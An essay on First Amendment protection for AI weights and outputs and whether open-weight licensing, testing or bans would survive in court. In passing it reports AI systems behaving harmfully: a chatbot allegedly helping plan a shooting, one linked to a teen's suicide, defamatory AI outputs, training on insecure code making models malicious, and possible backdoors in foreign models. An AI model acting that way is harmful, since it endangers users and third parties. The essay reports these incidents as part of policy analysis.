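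Courts also disagree about how broadly *Moody* applies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises a ruling from San Jose that protected platforms' decisions to block content but not their decisions to recommend it. Applied to AI, that reasoning might protect a model's refusals better than its answers. That would do little for an open developer, because users can train the refusals away.

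### Users' right to receive information

Barthold's main argument is based on the First Amendment right to receive information, so it doesn't require the information to have an author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda, in that case a Chinese magazine, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because sellers who had to answer for every book in the shop would offer the public fewer books. Barthold concludes that the government can't bypass readers' rights by pressuring AI companies.

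Mark and Scher accept part of this. They think text is speech only if someone intends to communicate through it, so being read is not enough. A user who asks a model to draft a letter has that intent, so they would protect the letter as the user's speech, made with a tool. They note that output becomes harder to treat as the user's speech as models act more independently, since the user controls less of the result.

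Barthold's argument is about outputs, and it applies to weights only indirectly, because people need weights to generate outputs. Rozenshtein concedes that this could matter. He says the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks the game's object code isn't speech. A restriction on weights might therefore violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. But most people use hosted services, so they don't need their own copy of the weights.

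That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The June 2026 order against Anthropic led the company to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone overnight. Six days later, EFF published *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, in which Noble and McSherry (2026) argued that free expression requires access to software tools such as language models. An activist who can't safely send questions to a company may have no practical alternative to downloaded weights, so a ban on publishing them could also cut off her access to the model's outputs. Under the Lawfare essay's reasoning, tools for expression would get some protection, but less than speech itself.

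The right to receive information seems most useful against a ban on Chinese open models, because *Lamont* concerned Americans' access to Chinese publications. The comparison isn't exact, since Corliss Lamont wanted to read a Chinese magazine, while people use Kimi K3's weights to generate text. An American who runs K3 at home receives the tool from China but produces the text in America.

### Court rulings on AI outputs

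The best-known ruling on model outputs came from a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy's suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose app had let him talk to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused in May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

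The company had compared its chatbots to other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted to know how they were similar, and Courthouse News quotes her complaint that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Barthold complains that Conway and other judges, including a Ninth Circuit panel, have treated Barrett's question as if it were an answer.

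Conway left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, though some headlines made her ruling sound more final. She said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called Conway's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised it. But TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Conway that outputs lack human intent and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human made. The clinic also said that judges need evidence before deciding such questions, which is a fair defence of her caution because she ruled before either side had presented any. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

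Three later disputes haven't settled the question either:

- In July 2026 a judge ruled that Google must defend a libel suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI tools, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how Starbuck hopes to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk. That requirement comes from the First Amendment. The case also shows a cost of the editorial theory, since a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression will find it harder to disown the false ones.
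- In October the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked a Minnesota law that bars software developers and others from letting users make fake nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged it under the First Amendment. The trial judge had refused to block it because xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).
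- A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court, saying that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The Minnesota case may be the most relevant to open weights because the law applies to people who supply the tool. A company like xAI can block requests on its own servers, but the publisher of an open image model can't block requests that users run on their own computers. If the law survives, such publishers may have to decide whether they can release image models at all.

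### One release under each theory

Suppose a university lab trains a language model on a century of newspapers and posts four things online: a paper about its methods, the training code in Python, the weights, and forty answers the model gave to history questions. The table shows what each theory would probably protect. The last row applies the test that Judge Krause set out for code in the New Jersey gun-file case.

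| Theory | Paper | Training code | Weights | Forty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between people (Rozenshtein, Mark and Scher) | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes, as part of what the lab is telling readers |
| Record of speech (Paradis) | Yes | Yes, but less than the weights | Yes | Yes, though he leaves outputs in general open |
| Editorial choice (Barthold, Özden) | Yes | Yes, as the lab's own writing | Arguably, as the result of the lab's choices | Yes |
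| Right to receive | Yes | Yes | Only as a means of getting outputs | Yes |
| Third Circuit's test for code | Yes, because it isn't code | Probably, if the lab shows how programmers use it | Only if the lab proves an expressive use | Yes, because they aren't code |

The forty answers are easier to treat as speech than most outputs because the lab chose and printed them to show readers what the model does. Even someone who thinks a chatbot's words are nobody's message could accept that the published selection is speech, just as a scientist's photographs of rust are speech although the rust isn't. An answer that a stranger later gets from the downloaded model is a harder case. Nobody at the lab chose it or will see it, so any protection would have to come from the stranger's rights or from the lab's earlier decisions about training.

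The biggest disagreement is about the code and the weights. Rozenshtein would protect the code but usually not the weights, while Paradis would protect the weights more strongly than the code. If a court followed Rozenshtein, the government could stop the lab from posting the weights but would have much more trouble suppressing the paper and the code.

The lab's university affiliation could also matter. Mark and Scher point out that Bernstein was an academic who wanted to discuss his work, and suggest that restricting a company's algorithms would raise different concerns. A company could reply that its engineers also publish papers and code for other researchers.

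### Does it matter that people can't read or study weights easily?

Paradis is right that unreadability alone doesn't stop a file from counting as speech. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, but the First Amendment still protects the song or article they carry. Speech doesn't need a clear meaning either, since the Supreme Court protects music without words.

But decoding a CD reproduces what the musicians recorded, whereas running a model produces a new answer that depends on the user's question. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does and generally don't convey particular ideas as a sentence does. He says existing law doesn't make protection depend on either fact. In the Third Circuit, however, a court applying Krause's test would ask how people use the code and what it communicates, so both facts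 could count against the publisher.

The fact that researchers study weights is also weaker evidence that weights are speech than it first appears. Cryptographers could learn Bernstein's idea by reading his program, whereas researchers who study weights are usually trying to discover something the developer doesn't know either. According to the Lawfare essay, leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin to explain a medium-sized model. Their work is closer to examining a cell than to following an argument, and a cell isn't speech even though a biologist's paper about it is.

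Some researchers would have a better claim to free speech protection. A researcher might find that changing a few thousand weights makes a model stop lying, and post the original and altered files so that colleagues can check the result. Those files would be part of a scientific exchange, much like the program that Bernstein posted for other cryptographers to attack. A court could protect that release without deciding that every weights file is speech. The argument would be weaker for a company that publishes a model for the general public, because most people who download a popular model want to use it rather than study it.

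Rozenshtein allows another exception for someone who posts weights as a protest against AI regulation. He says the First Amendment would apply to that protest, but the government could still win under the test from the draft-card case.

### Laws about what a model says or what it can do

Even if weights aren't speech, the government can't ban them for just any reason. The Lawfare essay agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It defends SB 1047 because the bill would have restricted models for the dangerous abilities they give people, not for the ideas they express. It compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be constitutional even though protesters couldn't burn effigies while it lasted.

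This argument works well for hacking. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers causes harm even if no one reads its output. A law against publishing such a model would target something like a burglar's tool.

The comparison to a fire lit in protest works less well for biological weapons. The fire would spread whether or not anyone understood the protest, but a model that explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous because someone may understand the explanation and follow it. The essay would still allow the restriction, arguing that the explanation is generally not any human's expression and that courts have let the government restrict some very dangerous speech. Paradis also thinks the government could forbid AI systems to generate instructions for making illegal drugs, but he would apply strict scrutiny to a law that stopped a developer from publishing the model itself.

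The bills in Congress don't separate the two kinds of danger. For example, FRONTIER's emergency power covers both cyberattacks by a model and help with developing a weapon, which a language model would provide largely by giving someone information.

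## Whether a licence to publish weights could survive in court

If a court decides that publishing weights has at least some First Amendment protection, the government could still restrict publication, but it would have to justify doing so. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government "a narrow path". A law that requires testing, gives officials a short deadline and sends disputes quickly to a judge could probably survive, but an export licence that officials can refuse as they see fit probably couldn't.

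### Why courts distrust licences to publish

When the government prosecutes someone for publishing something, it has to prove its case, and the public has usually seen the work already. Under a licensing system, the public can't see the work until an official approves it.

Maryland still licensed films this way in 1962, when Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, decided to challenge the system. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, he showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted it would have approved the film, but prosecuted him anyway and won a conviction.

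In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The justices didn't forbid states to demand films in advance, but they required safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- Any hold on the film before the court rules must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
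- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan wrote that "the censor's business is to censor", so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overruled the state's film censorship board in every reported case, but one successful appeal had taken six months. Few exhibitors would fight that long over one film, so the board's refusal was often final in practice. The Ninth Circuit judges who struck down the encryption rules in *Bernstein* found that those rules also lacked safeguards such as prompt court review.

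A deadline also has to be short. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's film censorship system took too long because 50 to 57 days could pass before the city had to go to court. The city's rules also didn't guarantee a prompt court decision. By this standard, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders look risky, although an emergency order about one model differs from a routine licence.

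A licence for weights might not need all these safeguards. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court doesn't require them for content-neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speech, citing a 2002 case about permits for gatherings in Chicago's parks. A licence for every model above 10^26 operations also looks content-neutral, but it can stop publication altogether, while a park permit governs when and where people speak. And if officials test whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, they are judging its answers, much as Maryland's censors judged films.

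### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

In June 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), holding in a short opinion that it had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. The Court did not define what would meet that burden.

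Justice Potter Stewart supplied the best-known test in his separate opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. He was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he couldn't say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Brennan was stricter and would have allowed a restraint only in wartime, to prevent an inevitable and immediate danger to troops or something comparable, according to FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study*.

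Harm from the release of a dangerous model would easily count as "irreparable" under Stewart's test. It would be much harder to show that the harm would "surely" follow and be "immediate", because someone would first have to download the model, decide to misuse it and succeed.

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government did persuade a judge to stop an article. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

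The government also had a better legal basis than in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when Congress had passed no law authorising courts to stop the newspapers from publishing. This time it could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the release of nuclear weapons data.

Scientists who supported the magazine disputed the danger, saying in a statement printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive* that many competent scientists might be able to work out the secret from public sources. People now make the same marginal-risk argument about open weights. Warren kept the injunction in place. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, it lasted six months and nineteen days and ended only because others published the information. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the government then dropped the case and the article appeared that November.

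*Progressive* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary order, which no appeals court reviewed. But it suggests that a judge may accept a small chance of an enormous harm as a reason to stop publication, at least for a while. It also suggests that such a restraint on an American model might end if a Chinese company published an equally capable one, since continuing to block the American release would then achieve very little.

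Mark and Scher add that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of the harm AI could do. Officials now have better evidence about AI's ability to hack, because Moonshot measured how often Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit real software. Evidence that a model would help someone cause a pandemic is still much less direct.

### How far judges defer on national security

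Judges have deferred more to general laws passed by Congress than to government attempts to stop a particular newspaper from publishing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to designated terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups, from Turkey and Sri Lanka, to settle disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned that even this help could free the groups' resources for violence. It didn't require proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

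Mark and Scher think the government could use *Holder* to defend limits on open models, because a dangerous model would also give terrorists resources they lack. However, the ban in *Holder* covered only help that people gave to designated groups or coordinated with them. Everyone could still write independently about the same subjects, whereas a ban on publishing weights would stop a developer from releasing them to anyone.

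The Court also said in *Holder* that it wasn't deciding harder cases. Techdirt's *In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises* (2025) criticises judges for relying on the decision elsewhere anyway, including in the TikTok case. A judge would therefore probably give weight to officials' predictions about what a model might do, but would have less reason to defer on whether a narrower rule would work, especially if other governments or companies already use one.

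### Four restrictions compared

No court has ruled on a law like any of these, so the table gives predictions. They assume that weights get at least some protection.

| Restriction | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | What would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing above a compute threshold | Probably fails | Uncertain | How many harmless models it blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses |
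| Discretionary export licence | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails | Whether officials have public criteria, deadlines and court review |
| Mandatory testing with a deadline and court review | Might pass | Probably passes | Whether the tests predict serious harm that existing models don't already make possible |
| Ban on using foreign models | Probably fails | Uncertain, and weaker for downloaded models than for hosted services | Whether the models endanger the Americans who use them |

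### A ban above a compute threshold

A law that punished anyone who published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might not count as a prior restraint, because the penalty would come after publication. Mark and Scher still think an outright ban comes close to one. If they are wrong, such a ban could avoid the *Freedman* safeguards, even though it would stop more releases than a licensing requirement would.

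The ban would still have trouble with strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but a compute threshold would block some harmless models and miss smaller dangerous ones. The Supreme Court explained in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a law doesn't have to fit its purpose perfectly. But a developer could point to the obvious alternative of testing each model and blocking only those that fail.

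Intermediate scrutiny would be easier for the government to satisfy because it wouldn't have to choose the least restrictive method. It could also argue that developers can still communicate by publishing papers and code or offering the model as a hosted service. A judge who followed *Corley*, the DVD case, might accept this without much evidence, while one who followed *Junger* would want proof that the ban reduced the harm. This would be easier to prove for hacking, where even a few months' delay can help defenders, than for biological threats.

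Opponents would also propose punishing misuse instead of publication. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. Punishing misuse is a realistic alternative for fraud or fake sexual images, where police can often find the offender. It is less convincing when the attacker is in another country, or when the harm cannot be reversed, as with a pandemic.

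### A discretionary export licence

A court would probably strike down an export licence requirement on procedural grounds, without deciding how dangerous the models are. Lutnick's letters about Fable 5, for example, gave no criteria for restoring the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. If BIS required a licence for open weights on similar terms, it could delay a release indefinitely, and the developer would have to bring any lawsuit.

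Even the more lenient rule for park permits requires adequate standards and access to a court. Unpublished standards wouldn't help a licence meet that rule, because a developer can't show that officials broke a standard it has never seen. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's testing framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published it by mid-October.

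The government's best response would be that exporting weights is mainly conduct, so a developer can't challenge the whole scheme as Bernstein did. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 ruling from Arizona that supports this argument. An engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code was speech, and the judge let the prosecution continue. But that case was about an unlawful export of particular software, so it provides much less support for requiring permission before someone publishes a file to the whole world.

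A licence requirement would be more likely to survive in court if BIS published its criteria, set a deadline for its decisions and went to court when it wanted to refuse a licence. The result would be close to mandatory testing. The government could also leave the general rules alone and ask a judge to block one especially dangerous release, as it did with an article in *The Progressive*. It would need strong evidence about that model, and preferably an act of Congress authorising the request.

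### Mandatory testing with a deadline and court review

Suppose developers had to submit their most capable models 30 days before publishing the weights. Officials would test the models for a short list of dangers, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Within those 30 days, officials would have to approve the release or sue, and if they sued, the developer would have to wait for a judge to decide.

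A licence requirement would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, since it would block only models that failed its tests. The law would have to define the dangers precisely. Mark and Scher suggest starting from the thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Using those thresholds would help show that the rule targets recognised risks, but open developers might object that their closed competitors had written the standard.

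The hardest question would be whether failing the test shows that releasing the model would add to the danger. A model might answer expert questions about viruses and still give a novice little practical help. Or it might give help that people can already get from another downloadable model. In either case, blocking the release would do little for the government's interest. A test that compared the new model with what is already available would therefore be easier to defend than one based on a fixed score.

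Salib, who co-wrote the Lawfare essay on SB 1047, argues elsewhere that AI outputs aren't protected speech. He warns that if courts decided they were, the safety laws most likely to prevent a catastrophe would be hard to defend. Mark and Scher describe another difficulty, which is that training a model to pass a safety test might also change what it says about other subjects. Researchers have found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A developer could call this side effect censorship. It is a reason to choose tests carefully, but it would be a weak reason to strike down a law that lets developers decide how to pass them.

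The testing law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted road safety and saving energy as important interests, and preventing a mass-casualty attack is plainly more important. According to the Lawfare essay, officials could still lose if, for example, they rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

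The law would be easier to defend if it covered closed models too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models in federal testing, but acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved agents using closed ones. If Congress tested only open models, their developers could ask why it had ignored closed ones. Congress could answer that only open releases are permanent. That difference would justify stricter treatment of open models, but not a complete exemption for closed ones.

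A duty to publish the test results would raise a separate free-speech issue, because it would force developers to speak. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and LawAI expects the level of scrutiny the Ninth Circuit applies in that case to affect other AI disclosure laws. Congress could reduce this risk by having developers report the results only to the government.

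### A ban on using foreign models

The two main precedents support opposite conclusions. In *Lamont*, the case about Chinese propaganda held at the post office, the Supreme Court objected even to making readers ask for the material, because this would deter them from requesting what officials had condemned. A ban on using Kimi K3 would be a much heavier burden than having to ask.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law on TikTok's ownership. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. They considered it content-neutral because it was meant to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, and they gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about that risk. They stressed that their decision was narrow.

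The Nation (2025) called the ruling very good news for AI regulation. That is probably right for a hosted Chinese chatbot, which receives its users' questions and could pass them to the Chinese government, but it is much less clear for downloaded weights, which send nothing to China by themselves.

The government would need a different reason for banning the downloaded model. It could argue that Chinese models write insecure code or contain hidden backdoors, but that claim would depend on tests of the models. If officials found a serious flaw in one model, they could ban that model or warn its users, which would be less restrictive than banning every Chinese model. If they objected to the political views in a model's answers, the case would resemble *Lamont* and the judge would probably apply strict scrutiny.

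The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights, so a judge might be more willing to uphold a rule limited to large hosting companies.

American users and websites would be better placed to sue than Moonshot. *Lamont* protects Americans who want to receive foreign material, but *Bigger than TikTok* finds that courts have no consistent way of deciding whether foreign-controlled organisations have First Amendment rights of their own. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes a right to use foreign communication platforms, possibly including AI platforms. This right would go further than *Lamont* and does not yet exist.

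The government could avoid most of these problems by limiting the ban to its own computers. TikTok defeated Montana's statewide ban in 2023, but the following month a federal judge upheld a ban on using the app on a Texas public university's devices, Lawfare reports. He found that the rule was reasonable and didn't favour any viewpoint.

### Vagle's proposal and the objection about speed

In his October 2026 article, Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, and that Congress needn't wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The protections would make the system more likely to survive if a court later decided that they were. Even if it decided that they weren't, developers would still have protection against slow, careless or hostile officials.

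Under *Freedman*, a licensing scheme would have to put the burden of proof on the government, set a short deadline and guarantee a prompt court ruling. Anthropic's draft bill partly meets these requirements, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge if it wanted to block a release.

One objection is that *Freedman* was about films. If a judge wrongly lets a cinema show a film, a later court can stop further showings, but nobody can recall published weights. If officials miss a deadline or a judge misunderstands the evidence, the mistake could therefore be permanent. Thorough testing may also take longer than 30 days, particularly if officials retrain the model as an attacker would. Mark and Scher worry that government agencies already work too slowly to keep up with AI.

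Part of the reply is that *Freedman* allows a short hold on publication while the judge decides, so officials only have to determine by the deadline whether to go to court. Developers could also submit models before they finish training them, just as the Court suggested in *Freedman* that distributors could submit films well before opening night. Some tests are also quick, such as the American and British assessment of K3.

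Courts can move quickly too. The Supreme Court decided *New York Times Co. v. United States* seventeen days after the first article appeared, and heard arguments the day it received the briefs. In *Freedman*, the Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. That law provided for a hearing one day after the two sides set out their positions, and a ruling within two days of the hearing.

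Quick court review has a drawback, because a judge may need time to understand classified tests and conflicting expert testimony. Temporary holds on publication are also controversial. In *New York Times v. United States*, Justice Brennan warned against treating the case as approval for future temporary restraints on the press, and two justices in *Freedman* rejected film censorship no matter how quickly a court reviewed it.

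Congress would also have to decide what happens if the hold expires before the judge rules. It could let the judge extend the hold once, after finding that the model is probably dangerous. Unlimited extensions would turn the hold into a ban. *The Progressive* waited more than six months under a "temporary" order, and Moonshot took about half that time to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

Testers may discover some dangers only after a model's release. A longer deadline for licensing decisions would let them catch some of these beforehand, but officials could avoid the rest only by refusing every model they weren't sure about.
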